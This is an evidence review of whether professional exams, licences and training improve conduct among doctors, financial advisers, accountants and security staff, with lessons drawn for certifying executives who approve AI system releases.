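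ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) covers 7,089 internists who see patients outside hospital, and nearly 900,000 Medicare patients. Among patients of doctors scoring in the top quarter, 28.6% received at least one test or treatment with little or no benefit, compared with 31% among patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Most of the difference came from thyroid hormone tests and prostate cancer tests in men aged 75 and over.

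In 2019 the American Diabetes Association changed its guidelines to encourage two classes of drug for high-risk patients, which made it possible to see which doctors act on new evidence. ABIM reported in autumn 2026 that prescriptions of one class rose over 30% more among patients of high-scoring endocrinologists than among patients of low-scoring ones. For the other class, the scores made no difference.

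All these studies probably understate how much an employer can learn from exams, because they leave out the worst candidates. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of the American licensing exam, notes that doctors who never passed could not practise and so had no patients to count.

### What happened when renewal became compulsory

Under ABIM's 1990 rule, internists who certified in 1991 had to renew by 2001, while similar doctors who certified in 1989 never had to be tested again. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014), also led by Gray, compared 956 internists from 1991 with 974 from 1989. It followed their Medicare patients in 1999 and 2000, before the 1991 group had to renew, and again from 2002 to 2005.

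The main outcome was hospital admissions that good outpatient care can often prevent. These rose from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 a year among the patients of doctors who had to renew, and from 37.0 to 61.4 among the patients of exempt doctors. A rise was expected because both groups of patients were getting older. After adjustment, the difference in growth between the groups was 0.1 per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. Against a rate of about 61, that rules out an effect of more than about 3% in either direction.

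Costs did grow more slowly in the renewal group, by $167 per patient per year, or about 2.5% of the average cost. If the saving is real, renewal may have led doctors to choose tests and referrals more sensibly, which would fit the later finding that high scorers order fewer pointless tests.

The National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS), a rival certifier that doesn't make doctors resit exams, has published reviews of the study in *Association Between Imposition of a Maintenance of Certification Requirement*. One reviewer suspects that the study's authors, mostly ABIM employees, searched for any benefit they could find after the main result showed none. He adds that the exempt doctors were older and had lower scores on their first exam. Another reviewer sees no red flags in the method and rates the study among the better ones. The second reviewer seems closer to the truth on design,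 because comparing growth instead of levels removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over time, though not differences that change as doctors age.

Another weakness of the design is that the 1991 group knew well before 2001 that they would face a test, and some may have started studying in 1999 or 2000. Any benefit from studying early would have counted in the "before" period and made renewal look less effective. *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014) reports one of the researchers as saying that the results neither ruled out nor supported an effect on quality. That is fair for quality in general, but the study did rule out a large effect on preventable admissions.

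Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, in *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, compared 71 internists whose certificates could expire with 34 whose certificates could not, all working at four medical centres for military veterans in 2012 and 2013. The two groups did equally well on ten measures, such as screening for bowel cancer and controlling blood pressure.

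The study by Hayes and colleagues is weaker evidence than the other study. It covers one year, so it can't show whether either group was improving. It includes only 105 doctors, and for some measures the confidence interval is wide enough to include both a large benefit and a large harm. The analysis adjusted for years since certification, but the two groups differ by definition in when they certified, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of experience. NBPAS points out that the researchers had no conflict of interest and treats the paper as proof that renewal has no effect on the quality of care, but a study this small can't prove that.

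### Why scores predict more than renewal achieves

Exam scores can predict patient deaths even though compulsory renewal changes little. A score reflects a doctor's schooling, memory and habits over decades, but renewal can improve patients' outcomes only by changing how she practises or removing her from practice.

Recertification seldom removes doctors from practice. ABMS cites a survey in which 82% of hospitals let surgeons and other specialists keep working there after their certificates had expired. Both groups in the 1989 and 1991 comparison had passed the original exam, so they had already been screened before the study began.

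That leaves teaching, and the effect of even useful teaching would be hard to detect. Suppose 38 in every 1,000 patients die under the weakest quarter of doctors and 35 in every 1,000 under the rest, which is close to the gap Gray and colleagues found. Suppose also that studying for renewal brings one in five of the weakest doctors up to the standard of the rest. Average mortality would fall from 35.75 to 35.6 per 1,000, or about 0.4%. That would save 1,500 lives over ten million admissions. Yet the 2014 study could not have detected a percentage change even five times as large in the outcome it measured.

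Renewal may still help a little, or help only the weakest doctors. But the evidence rules out the possibility that re-examining everyone produces gains anywhere near the 18.9% gap between doctors who renew and doctors who lapse. If the 2014 result carries over to patients in hospital, most of that gap must come from who the doctors are.

The best evidence that renewal teaches doctors something is their own reports. According to ABIM, 95% of respondents in one survey said they had learned from LKA questions, and 73% said the LKA had changed or would change how they care for patients. But ABMS justifies outside testing by arguing that doctors are poor judges of their own skills. If so, they are probably also poor judges of how much a test has taught them.

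ABMS has a stronger case for projects in which doctors measure and improve care on their own wards. Some boards gave doctors credit towards renewing their certification for this work, and ABMS reports that groups of children's doctors reduced infections in intensive care and deaths after heart surgery. The improvements may have come more from the projects than from the credit. For an executive, the nearest equivalent would be reviewing her past release decisions with colleagues, which is different from taking a multiple-choice exam.

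### Passing and discipline

ABMS also lists studies in seven specialties, including anaesthesia and surgery, in which doctors who kept up their certification were less likely to be disciplined by a state medical board, which can restrict or revoke a licence.

One of these studies followed 47,971 internists who first certified between 1990 and 2003. About 2% faced discipline after their first ten years. Those who had not passed the renewal exam within ten years were slightly more than twice as likely to be disciplined as those who had. Higher exam scores were associated with fewer disciplinary actions, and the discipline tended to be milder when the doctor had passed.

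Conscientiousness may explain part of the link, since conscientious people both sit exams on time and behave well, but the study gives some reason to doubt that it explains all of it. Doctors who took the exam and failed had about the same discipline rate as those who never took it. If conscientious doctors were simply more likely to take the exam, those who failed should have had a lower rate than those who never took it. The result also held when the researchers adjusted for supervisors' ratings of each doctor's professionalism during training. But the ratings in Gray and colleagues' study did not predict how patients fared, so this adjustment may not remove much of the effect of conscientiousness.

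Discipline is also an imperfect measure of harm, because boards rely on reports and act in only a small minority of cases. Still, these results are medicine's closest evidence on conduct, as opposed to skill. Here again, the exam identifies doctors at higher risk, but the results don't show that taking it changed them.

States also require doctors to attend continuing education to keep their licences, and some require much more than others. Discipline rates among the 47,971 internists did not differ with the amount required, but they did differ with test scores.

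### Who does the research

Critics often object that certifying boards study themselves. ABIM employed three of the Pennsylvania study's five authors, and according to Sensible Medicine, three ABIM employees also co-wrote the LKA mortality study. ABIM earns part of its income from the exams, so its staff have an interest in finding that exams matter. Independent researchers could in principle repeat the work, but they would need the boards' score files.

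The conflict of interest justifies some caution about the size of the positive results, especially where the analysts had many choices to make. It doesn't make the findings false, and ABIM's own staff also published two null results: the 2014 finding that renewal did not reduce preventable admissions, and the finding that supervisors' ratings predicted nothing. The critics have a financial interest too, since NBPAS competes with ABIM for doctors' fees.

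*Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, a critical commentary, cites a tally of 33 studies. Renewing certification was associated with better results in 16, no difference in 14 and worse results in three. This kind of count gives a study of 105 doctors the same weight as one of thousands, and studies that find no difference are often too small to detect one. But according to the commentary, all the studies, including the 16 that favor renewal, are too poor to support firm conclusions.

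ABMS cites a 2016 survey of more than 4,500 doctors in which only 24% found certification renewal activities relevant to their patients and 14% thought them worth the time and effort.

The boards reply that the evidence as a whole favours renewal, that knowledge fades after training, and that the new quarterly questions address the main complaints. ABMS concedes that results range from no association to strong associations, and that nearly all of them predate the new system. Its research foundation began funding outside researchers in 2024.

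Sensible Medicine proposes answering the question more directly with a trial that randomly assigns doctors to either the board's testing or ordinary continuing education. It blames ABIM's monopoly for the lack of such a trial. A trial would need to be enormous to detect a 0.4% reduction in deaths, so it would probably have to measure more common outcomes, such as unnecessary tests or late diagnoses.

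### Courses without an exam

The American Medical Association recommended in 2014 that boards drop their exams and let doctors renew through courses of their own choice. The American Board of Medical Specialties refused, arguing that a certificate based on attendance alone is only a "Certificate of Participation". Most short AI courses for executives award similar certificates.

Attending courses helps doctors somewhat, and the evidence on teaching is much better than the evidence on exams. Forsetlund, O'Brien and colleagues (2021), in *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, collected 215 studies for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane concludes that, compared with doing nothing, meetings probably improve both health workers' practice and their patients' health.

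The gains are small. *Improving knowledge and changing behavior towards guideline based decisions in diabetes care* cites figures from an earlier edition of the review, which included 81 trials. Compliance with recommended practice typically improved by 6% compared with no course, and the middle half of the results ranged from 1.8% to 15.9%. Patient outcomes improved by 3%. Some of what doctors learn is therefore either not used in patients' care or does not improve their outcomes.

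The earlier edition also found that mixing lectures with discussion or practice seemed to help more than either alone, which favours a course where executives discuss real cases. Courses had smaller effects when they tried to change complicated behaviour or when the outcomes were less serious. Deciding whether to release an AI system is complicated, which suggests that a course for executives would do less than a typical course for doctors, but the consequences can be very serious, which suggests that it might do more.

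## Do exams and licences make finance professionals behave better?

Finance has better records of conduct than medicine, where hospital records show how well doctors treat patients but not much about whether they are honest. American regulators publish complaints, fines and dismissals for people who sell investments, so researchers can see who cheated clients and which exams they had passed. The most useful evidence comes from 2010, when regulators cut the share of ethics questions in an exam for investment advisers. Advisers who had passed the older version were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. By contrast, a rule that made accountants study for an extra year reduced the number of new accountants and did not make them noticeably better.

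### The 2010 change to the advisers' exam

In the United States, people who sell investments and also want to charge for advice usually have to register as investment advisers, which means passing exams such as the Series 66. NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, designs the Series 66, and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, runs it. Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught*, reports that people who pass have on average already worked in the industry for five years.

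The rules and ethics part of the exam covers record-keeping, how advisers may charge, when they may hold clients' money, and their fiduciary duty to act in the client's interest instead of their own. The technical part covers topics such as financial ratios and the features of different investments. On 1 January 2010, the share of the exam devoted to rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50%, because people in the field had called for more technical training. NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) lists 100 questions, so about 30 questions moved from rules and ethics to the technical part.

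Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, treated the change as a natural experiment. According to MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), a press release about the research, they studied nearly 1.2 million people who worked at American brokerages between 2007 and 2017. This total includes people who never took the Series 66. The misconduct records came mainly from BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, which lists customer complaints, regulatory actions, dismissals and criminal cases. About 8% of people in the industry have some misconduct on their record, ranging from failing to tell a customer about an investment's risks to forging a signature.

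Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers across the industry who worked in the same branch of the same firm in the same year but had passed the exam at different times. For example, two advisers in one branch in 2014 might have passed in 2009 and 2010. They would have the same managers and sales targets and serve clients from the same town, so the branch couldn't explain any difference in their behaviour. The researchers also allowed for differences in qualifications and experience.

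In any given year, advisers who had passed the older exam were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct than those who had passed the newer one. For example, if eight in every 1,000 advisers with the newer exam committed misconduct in a year, about six in every 1,000 with the older exam would have.

That is a big effect for 30 exam questions, but it is more plausible given that candidates study what is likely to come up. Moving 30 questions probably shifted many hours of reading from client duties to ratios and yields. Still, this is one study of one exam, and a result this large deserves some suspicion until another study replicates it. Ethics Unwrapped's *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, a summary from an ethics-teaching project at the University of Texas, praises the research but acknowledges that self-serving bias contributes to its praise.

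### Did the exam teach people or filter them?

The older exam could have reduced misconduct by teaching advisers rules they would otherwise have broken by accident, by changing their sense of what is acceptable, or by selecting a more honest group of people.

Kowaleski and colleagues tested the first explanation by looking separately at 18,754 incidents of theft, fraud and deceit, which people know are wrong without taking an exam. The gap between the two groups of advisers was similar for these incidents, so ignorance of the rules can't be the whole explanation.

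The theft result could still come from selection, because an exam that let in more dishonest people would also lead to more theft. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that selection alone does not explain their findings, and differences between advisers give some support to that view. The least experienced advisers responded most to the exam's content, while those with several years in the industry, or with misconduct already on their record, responded little or not at all. If the older exam had mainly kept out careless or dishonest candidates, it should have done so among experienced candidates too. Teaching is more likely to have its largest effect on people who haven't yet formed habits.

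The timing of the exam change leaves some doubt about these findings. Candidates who knew about the change could have chosen which version to sit, and organised people who hurried to take the exam in 2009 may also keep good records and stay out of trouble. People who qualified before 2010 also started advising during or before the financial crisis, which may have made them more cautious. The researchers adjusted for gender and early career experience, among other things, but such adjustments rarely account for everything.

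Another worry is that regulators may change an exam's difficulty and content at the same time. RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010) reports that, on the same date, the Series 65, a related exam for advisers, went from 45 legal questions out of 130 to 40, and its pass mark rose from 68.5% to 72%. If the Series 66 also became harder to pass, that is unlikely to explain the results, since a higher pass mark should have kept out more weak candidates.

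### What the comparison leaves out

Everybody in the comparison had passed an exam and studied some ethics, so the study can't show whether advisers who pass an exam behave better than they would have without one. It shows that, among people who must study for an exam, what they study affects how they behave.

The research also measures only one kind of harm. Sutherland points out that the extra technical questions may have led advisers to give better recommendations, which it did not assess. An honest adviser who misunderstands a bond can lose a client as much money as a dishonest one. Shifting 30 questions back to ethics may therefore reduce fraud but increase honest mistakes, and nobody knows which change matters more to clients. Regulators have not restored the old balance. CertFuel, which sells exam preparation, puts the section on laws, regulations and guidelines at 45% of today's Series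 66.

The same choice arises with an AI exam for executives. The head of products with the medicines chatbot could make a technical mistake by misreading the Spanish test results, or commit misconduct by leaving the three missed warnings out of her report to the board. The adviser study gives some reason to think an exam could make misconduct less likely, but it provides no evidence about technical mistakes.

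### Bad firms and early leavers

The exam's content made less difference to advisers at firms where misconduct was common. MIT Sloan's release describes misconduct as contagious, and it seems that colleagues' daily behaviour can outweigh what an adviser studied for an exam. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve a reckless company by sending its managers on a course.

Advisers who had passed the older, ethics-heavy exam were also more likely to leave firms that ran into scandal. In 2016 the public learned that staff at the bank Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts to generate fees and meet sales targets. Among Wells Fargo's advisers, those who had passed that exam were the most likely to leave after the news broke.

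Walsh, in *Can ethics be taught?*, an article for MIT Sloan, reports that advisers who took the older exam were 6.5% more likely to leave firms before major scandals became public. When more of these advisers left a firm in one year, the firm was more likely to have a scandal the next. Sutherland's explanation is that employees can see the early signs, such as aggressive selling or managers who don't discipline offenders.

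A regulator could use such departures as a warning. But they can also hurt clients, because the less scrupulous advisers stay and keep selling. Similarly, an executive who resigns over an AI launch doesn't stop it. The finding shows that ethics preparation can make people less willing to take part in wrongdoing, but not that it makes them more willing or able to prevent it.

### An extra year of study for accountants

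American law lets only certified public accountants (CPAs) audit public companies. The CPA licence requires a national exam, work experience and a minimum amount of university study, which used to be 120 semester hours, or about four years. From the 1980s the accountants' professional body, the AICPA, campaigned to raise the minimum to 150 hours, arguing that this would improve the quality of audits. Every state adopted the change over about three decades.

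The exam stayed the same for everyone, so researchers could use the rule to study the effect of requiring more preparation. Because states adopted the rule at different times, researchers could compare states that had adopted it with states that hadn't yet.

Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, tracked the number of first-time exam candidates at each university from 1984 to 2004. The rule cut that number by about 15%. In the year before it took effect, the number rose by 21% as students hurried to take the exam under the old terms.

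Strong candidates stayed away as well as weak ones. The number who passed all four sections of the exam in one sitting fell by 10%, and the number who failed all four fell by 14%, a difference small enough to be chance. Losing strong candidates harms the quality of accountants, and losing those who fail doesn't improve it, since they never become CPAs. Barrios suggests that able students have better-paid alternatives, so an extra year costs them more.

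After the rule, the share of candidates who passed everything at once rose slightly, from 16% to 17%, but the average number of such candidates per university and sitting fell from 3.75 to 2.87. The share rose only because the number of weak candidates fell even faster, so the pass rate alone would have hidden the drop in strong candidates.

To find out whether the extra study made better accountants, Barrios collected the online résumés of 17,592 CPAs in 11 states. Among people of the same sex who had started work in the same year, those subject to the rule took about as long as the others to reach partner, stayed about as long with each employer, and left public accounting at about the same rate. The two groups' job descriptions were also equally complex, although the rule's supporters had promised better communication skills. In the raw data, people subject to the rule were promoted faster,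 but they had graduated 14 years later on average, and careers had sped up for everybody.

Promotions are an imperfect measure of an accountant's quality, and online résumés can be incomplete. Barrios warns that accountants may have improved in ways his data don't capture. However, in the same résumés, people with master's degrees were promoted faster than those without, so the measure can detect some real differences. The estimates are also fairly precise, putting the rule's effect on time spent in public accounting between 71 days less and 217 days more, compared with a typical stay of about seven years.

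Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2024), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, searched states' disciplinary records for accountants and found no change after the rule, either in minor offences such as unpaid dues or in serious ones such as tax fraud and theft. Only about 0.5% of CPAs ever face discipline, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, the finding matches the one for American internists, whose discipline rates did not vary with the amount of continuing education their states required.

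The same research found that after the rule, fewer CPAs passed the exam on their first attempt and more needed several. The number of new Black and Hispanic CPAs fell by 26%, compared with 14% for other groups. The declines were concentrated in states that offered students the least financial aid. The extra year seems to have selected candidates partly by whether they could afford it, which is unrelated to how well they can audit.

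The extra year achieved so little partly because most states didn't specify what students should learn in it. Candidates could take a master's degree in accounting, a second major, or a set of unrelated courses. The first version of Oklahoma's bill required graduate courses, but four-year universities, which could not offer them, lobbied against it. The bill passed only after legislators allowed other advanced courses.

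Requiring more accounting courses might not have been a good solution either. Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants?* describes a 2026 working paper by Anthony Le and Parth Shah on states that required more credits in accounting. CPAs there earned less and were much less likely to move to jobs outside accounting. Le and Shah argue that specialised study weakens workers' bargaining power because their skills are worth less elsewhere. If they are right, a narrow credential could make it harder for its holder to refuse an order, because she would find it harder to get another job.

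States are now undoing the 150-hour rule. At least half have created routes that let candidates replace some study with work experience, and by June 2026 only a few had not changed their requirements (Hagy, 2026, *States overhaul 150-hour rule*). In August the mayor of Washington, D.C. signed a bill to create an alternative path and sent it to Congress for a 30-day review (Hagy, 2026, *D.C. mayor signs pathways bill*).

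### Analysts, fund managers and a hard exam

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) charter is a voluntary certification in investment analysis, known for its very hard exams. Unlike the advisers' exam, it is meant to improve skill, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

*Sell-Side Financial Analysts and the CFA® Program* (Kang, Li and Su, 2018) examines analysts at banks and brokerages who recommend which shares to buy. Between 1993 and 2015, the recommendations of analysts who completed the programme improved, and they became more likely to join the All-America Research Team, *Institutional Investor* magazine's ranking. Kang, Li and Su attribute both gains to the curriculum.

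The comparison follows the same people over time, so raw ability can't explain the gains. But someone who decides to spend years on exams may also be working harder at her job. The ranking also depends on reputation, which the charter itself might improve. The research appeared in a journal published by the CFA Institute, which awards the charter, and one of the three researchers is a charterholder. Still, the better recommendations are the closest thing in finance to evidence that a demanding certification teaches a professional skill.

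The results were different for fund managers. Bloomberg's *CFA Study Casts Doubt on Whether Passing Test Is Key* reported on research covering more than 6,000 of them. Managers without the CFA charter were more likely to perform well over long periods, and skill was more closely linked to experience than to the charter. Andrew Clare, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, told Bloomberg that some of the more experienced managers probably lack the charter because they are older. The charter could therefore look useless, or even harmful, because its holders are younger.

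Fund managers also compete with one another, so if the curriculum made all of them better at valuing companies, prices would adjust and few would gain an advantage. A safety credential doesn't have this problem, because a health company that tests its chatbot properly makes its patients safer whatever its rivals do. The fund managers' results are therefore a poor guide to what a hard exam could do for safety decisions. The analysts' results are a slightly better guide, since an analyst learns within months whether a recommendation was good. However, many AI executives don't get feedback that fast.

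### Certified planners and the wrong comparison

A Certified Financial Planner (CFP) helps households with savings, pensions and insurance. Certification requires an approved university course, a multi-part exam, and three years of relevant experience, or two if supervised (CFP Board, 2019). Planners must also accept a code of conduct stricter than the legal minimum. One would expect them to have cleaner records than their competitors.

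In *Badges of Misconduct*, by contrast, Camarda, Lee and colleagues (2023) rated all 625,980 people registered with FINRA and found elevated misconduct among certified planners. But FINRA registers traders, researchers, assistants and executives as well as advisers, and an industry estimate put the number of financial advisers in the whole country at only about 292,000 in 2020. People who never meet clients have little chance to mislead them, so including them may make planners look worse by comparison.

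An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 registered people are advisers, and 10% of advisers have misconduct on their record, against 1% of the other 6,000. Suppose also that 1,000 of the advisers are certified planners and that certification has no effect on misconduct. Then 10% of the certified planners have a record of misconduct, compared with 4% of the 9,000 uncertified people (300 advisers and 60 others). Certified planners are two and a half times as likely to have a record, only because they all have client-facing jobs.

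Florida's records for 2015 show a very similar pattern. Among all 26,666 registered people, the odds of misconduct in advisory work were 1.86 times as high for certified planners as for the rest. When researchers kept only the 8,825 people a data company identified as financial advisers, the difference was no longer statistically significant. When they also adjusted for factors such as age and years in the industry, certified planners' odds were about 16% lower than other advisers'.

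That final figure is much less certain than the change of sign suggests. The data company identified advisers partly by matching keywords and making assumptions from home values, so it must have misclassified some. Certified planners may also have richer clients or work for more careful firms. The 16% could reflect training, the code of conduct, or the kind of person who signs up for a voluntary exam. It is reassuring that the people behind the Florida figures agreed on them despite having opposing interests. One was a certified planner, and another, Camarda, had sued the CFP Board and given up his own certification.

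Planners may also behave well because they fear losing the certification, but it is unclear how real that threat is. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* checked about 72,000 planners in the board's public directory and found that 6,300 had complaints or other serious entries in BrokerCheck. Roth (2026), a critic who for years compared the board's published penalties with BrokerCheck, remains unconvinced that the board enforces its own standard. Kevin Keller replied for the board that its enforcement process "has teeth".

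Anyone who studies AI credentials will face the same problem as Camarda and colleagues. People with an AI governance certification will tend to work where companies build and release AI systems, so they will appear in more incident reports than other managers. A fair study would have to compare them with uncertified people who make the same kinds of decisions.

### Which features of a credential seem to matter?

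Of the features of exams and licences that researchers have been able to separate, exam content has the best evidence of affecting conduct. The adviser study compared people who took the same exam for the same job but with a different mix of questions. Their conduct differed in the areas that the removed questions had covered. This fits the idea that teaching improves only what it covers. If so, an exam full of legal definitions would do little to help an executive judge whether 40 Spanish test questions are enough.

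Timing may matter nearly as much, and the evidence on it is discouraging for executive credentials. Newcomers responded most, and advisers with several years of experience barely responded. A head of products with 20 years in the industry looks more like the experienced advisers. She could still be new to AI, which might be enough if the exam had worked mainly by teaching facts. But the results for theft suggest that it worked by shaping people's sense of what is acceptable, and that is probably harder to change late in a career. It might be better to train and test product managers and engineers in their first years, long before they can approve a launch.

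Nobody has isolated the effect of exam rigour in finance. That would take a case where the pass mark rose while the syllabus stayed the same, and the 2010 changes to the advisers' exams altered the syllabus too. A demanding exam can clearly sort people, as it does among doctors, and the CFA results are weak evidence that preparing for one can teach analysts something.

The evidence for making training longer is the weakest. An extra year of loosely defined study cost accountants a great deal, and researchers who looked at promotions, exam results, discipline and job advertisements found almost no benefit. A company that wants a better AI course for its leaders would probably gain more from choosing the decisions it wants to improve and testing leaders on them than from adding days.

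## Do security certificates and training prevent mistakes and breaches?

Nobody appears to have shown that organisations with certified security staff suffer fewer breaches, even though the US Department of Defense has relied on certifications for some 20 years. Researchers have tested security training more rigorously, in randomised trials with thousands of employees. In two of the largest trials, training either reduced mistakes slightly or increased them, while a short warning at the top of suspicious emails cut mistakes by about two-thirds.

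AI credentials draw directly on IT security. ISACA's AI security certification, for example, builds on CISM and CISSP, so its value depends partly on theirs.

### The main certifications

The Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) is a mid-career certification for people who design or manage an organisation's security. According to an American National Standards Institute (ANSI) fact sheet, candidates need five years of related work, or four with a degree, and must pass an exam on eight subjects, including network security and risk management. Holders renew every three years by paying annual fees and collecting 120 credits of further education. The issuer, (ISC)2, can revoke the certification of anyone who knowingly breaks its code of ethics, but the CISSP is not a licence.

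ISACA's Certified Information Security Manager (CISM) is for people who run security programmes. A few certifications also require a practical test. *Examining the Level of Educational Factors on Reducing Data Security Breaches* (Ukpere and Brown, 2018) gives the example of the Offensive Security Certified Professional, whose candidates must break into a practice network.

A practical exam seems better suited to executives than a multiple-choice one. For example, an examiner could give the head of products a flawed test report and grade what she decides. But the case for practical exams in security rests mostly on common sense, since nobody seems to have compared the breach records of people who passed different kinds of exam.

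### The Defense Department's mandate

In 2004 DoD issued Directive 8570, which required training and certification for security managers and for anyone with administrator access to its systems. The directive affected more than 100,000 soldiers, civilians and contractors, according to *Training and Educating the DoD Cybersecurity Workforce* (Wagner and Olechnowicz, 2011). The department accepted industry certifications instead of creating its own.

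Wagner and Olechnowicz worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which helped DoD decide which certifications to accept. Institute staff examined course material, lab exercises and exams, and interviewed certification holders. Vendors improved their courses and questions as a result. This kind of review can show that an exam covers the right subjects, but not that people who pass it keep networks safer.

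DoD (2015) replaced the directive with a new one, numbered 8140, and DoD's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023) replaced the old directive's manual. The department now also calls itself the Department of War (DoW). According to DoW's *Forging the Future* (2026), the policy covers 184,000 military and civilian staff in 76 kinds of job.

The new rules no longer require a certification. *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026), a set of slides by an official who works on the programme, explains that staff can show their basic knowledge with one of 61 certifications, a degree or a government course. They must then show on the job that they can do the work, and study for 20 hours a year. Mark Gorak, another official, said in GovCIO Media's *DOD Shifts Cyber Workforce Strategy to Prioritize Skills Over Pedigree* that he cared more about "people who can actually do the job"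 than about their pedigree.

The policy will soon cover AI, and staff in data and AI jobs must meet the basic requirement by 15 February 2028. These jobs include AI risk and ethics specialists, people who test AI systems, and "AI innovation leaders".

### Did anyone check whether the mandate worked?

DoD doesn't appear to have published any evaluation of whether the mandate reduced breaches. It may have done one privately, since it has good reasons to keep its breach records secret. It mostly collects information about staffing. Isnor's slides describe reports on how many people are qualified and by which route, and a database with more than 50 indicators, including vacancy rates, turnover and time to hire. A commander could learn from these that 95% of her security staff are qualified, but not whether they stop more attacks than before.

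DoD's qualification deadlines don't provide a good natural experiment either. Cybersecurity staff had to qualify by February 2025 and general IT staff a year later. Because the deadlines differ by type of job and not by base or unit, researchers can't easily compare similar networks with and without qualified staff.

Starland (2014), in *Analysis of Management vs. Technical Personnel Perceptions*, searched for academic research on whether the 8570 training was effective and found none. He then interviewed 15 managers and 15 technical staff at one DoD site on the west coast. Most of them thought the training had not improved their work, usually because they already knew the material or found it too general. But all 15 technical staff and 13 of the 15 managers said it provided basic concepts and a shared vocabulary.

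Several answers fit the box-ticking pattern. Twelve people in each group said they got certified because they had to. Twelve of the technical staff said instructors taught to the test, and 11 of the managers valued certification because it showed potential customers that the workforce was qualified. The few people who were new to security found the training helpful, much as the investment advisers' exam mainly affected newcomers.

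These are opinions from 30 people at one site, and they could be too harsh, since people who resent a compulsory course may not notice what they learned from it. But they are some of the most direct evidence about a policy that has covered more than 100,000 people.

Civilian agencies have a similar problem. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed whether 23 of them had followed federal guidance on evaluating their programmes for security staff. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director tell agencies to assess whether these programmes are effective, considering costs, benefits and performance. The Director's office neither agreed nor disagreed.

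### A correlation that could mean two opposite things

Ukpere and Brown's survey is one of the few attempts to link managers' certifications to breaches. They sent a questionnaire to 434 information security managers in Illinois, and 101 replied. Managers reported their education, certifications, training and experience, and the breaches their organisations suffered between 2012 and 2017. Those with more certifications tended to report more breaches (correlation +0.315).

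Ukpere and Brown report a correlation of +0.315 between managers' certifications and a measure of breaches. On a scale from −1 to +1, this is a moderate link in which the two tend to rise together, and certifications account for about 10% of the variation in the breach measure. But the paper describes that measure inconsistently. The table presents it as the number of breaches, which would mean that managers with more certifications tended to have more breaches, while the text presents it as the reduction in breaches, which would mean that they tended to do better.

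The table seems to fit the method better than the text does. Measuring a reduction requires a count before and a count after, but the survey covered a single five-year period. The text would still be right if the survey scored answers so that a higher number meant fewer breaches. The statistical tests don't show which is right, because Ukpere and Brown say both that they accepted the hypotheses of no relationship and that the relationships were significant. They also list years of experience among the significant factors, although its correlation was 0.115 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.255).

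Even if it were clear that certified managers had more breaches, certification might not be the cause. A big bank attracts more attackers than a small shop and can also afford more certified staff. A company may pay for its manager's exams because it has just been hacked. A well-trained manager may also notice and report intrusions that a weaker one would miss.

If certified managers had fewer breaches, that could be because rich companies buy both certifications and better security software. Managers with more certifications probably also have more education and training. Ukpere and Brown correlated each factor with breaches separately, so they can't tell which one matters. Managers may also not know about every breach or not want to admit to one.

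*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger survey, of 7,089 organisations in Korea, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. This survey doesn't show that the training caused the difference either, because well-run organisations probably train their staff more and also do many other things to prevent incidents.

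### Finding flaws in code

Experiments can avoid these problems by giving everyone the same task. Researchers hired 30 web developers to review a small application with seven known security flaws, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report possible flaws.

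The CISSP certification requires five years of experience. If experience doesn't reliably make people better at spotting flaws, that requirement may be less useful than it seems.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether developers miss flaws because they aren't looking for them. They randomly assigned 150 developers to four groups and asked each person to review a piece of code. The flaws in the experiment were an error message that gave away sensitive information and a weak encryption method. One group received no special instructions, and another was told that the researchers were interested in security. The other two groups were told the same and given a checklist, which for one group was short and tailored to the code.

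Developers who received the instruction were about eight times as likely to find the flaw as those who did not. The checklists made no significant further difference, even when tailored to the flaws in the code.

Many of these developers therefore already knew enough to recognise the flaws but did not use that knowledge until somebody asked. Braz and colleagues describe similar results from an earlier experiment in which 40 computer science students wrote code to store users' passwords. None of the students given ordinary instructions stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 who were told to make the storage secure achieved some protection.

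A certification shows that someone can answer security questions when asked, but it may not predict whether she will raise them herself. A board that wants the head of products to think about missed drug warnings might gain more by asking her for the failure rate in each language than by sending her on a course. However, the request also hints that there is something to find, and it might stop working if the board repeated it at every review.

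### Phishing training at a hospital system

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers use embedded training, in which they send their staff fake phishing emails and show anyone who clicks a web page explaining the mistake. This method suits researchers because they can send thousands of people the same email and count the clicks.

Ho and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, over eight months in 2023. Each employee got about one fake email a month. One randomly chosen group saw only an error page after clicking. The other four groups saw training that was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

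People in the training groups clicked on fake emails less often, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average. If 1,400 of a hospital's 10,000 staff would click on a typical fake email without training, about 1,230 still would with training, and an attacker may need only one of them.

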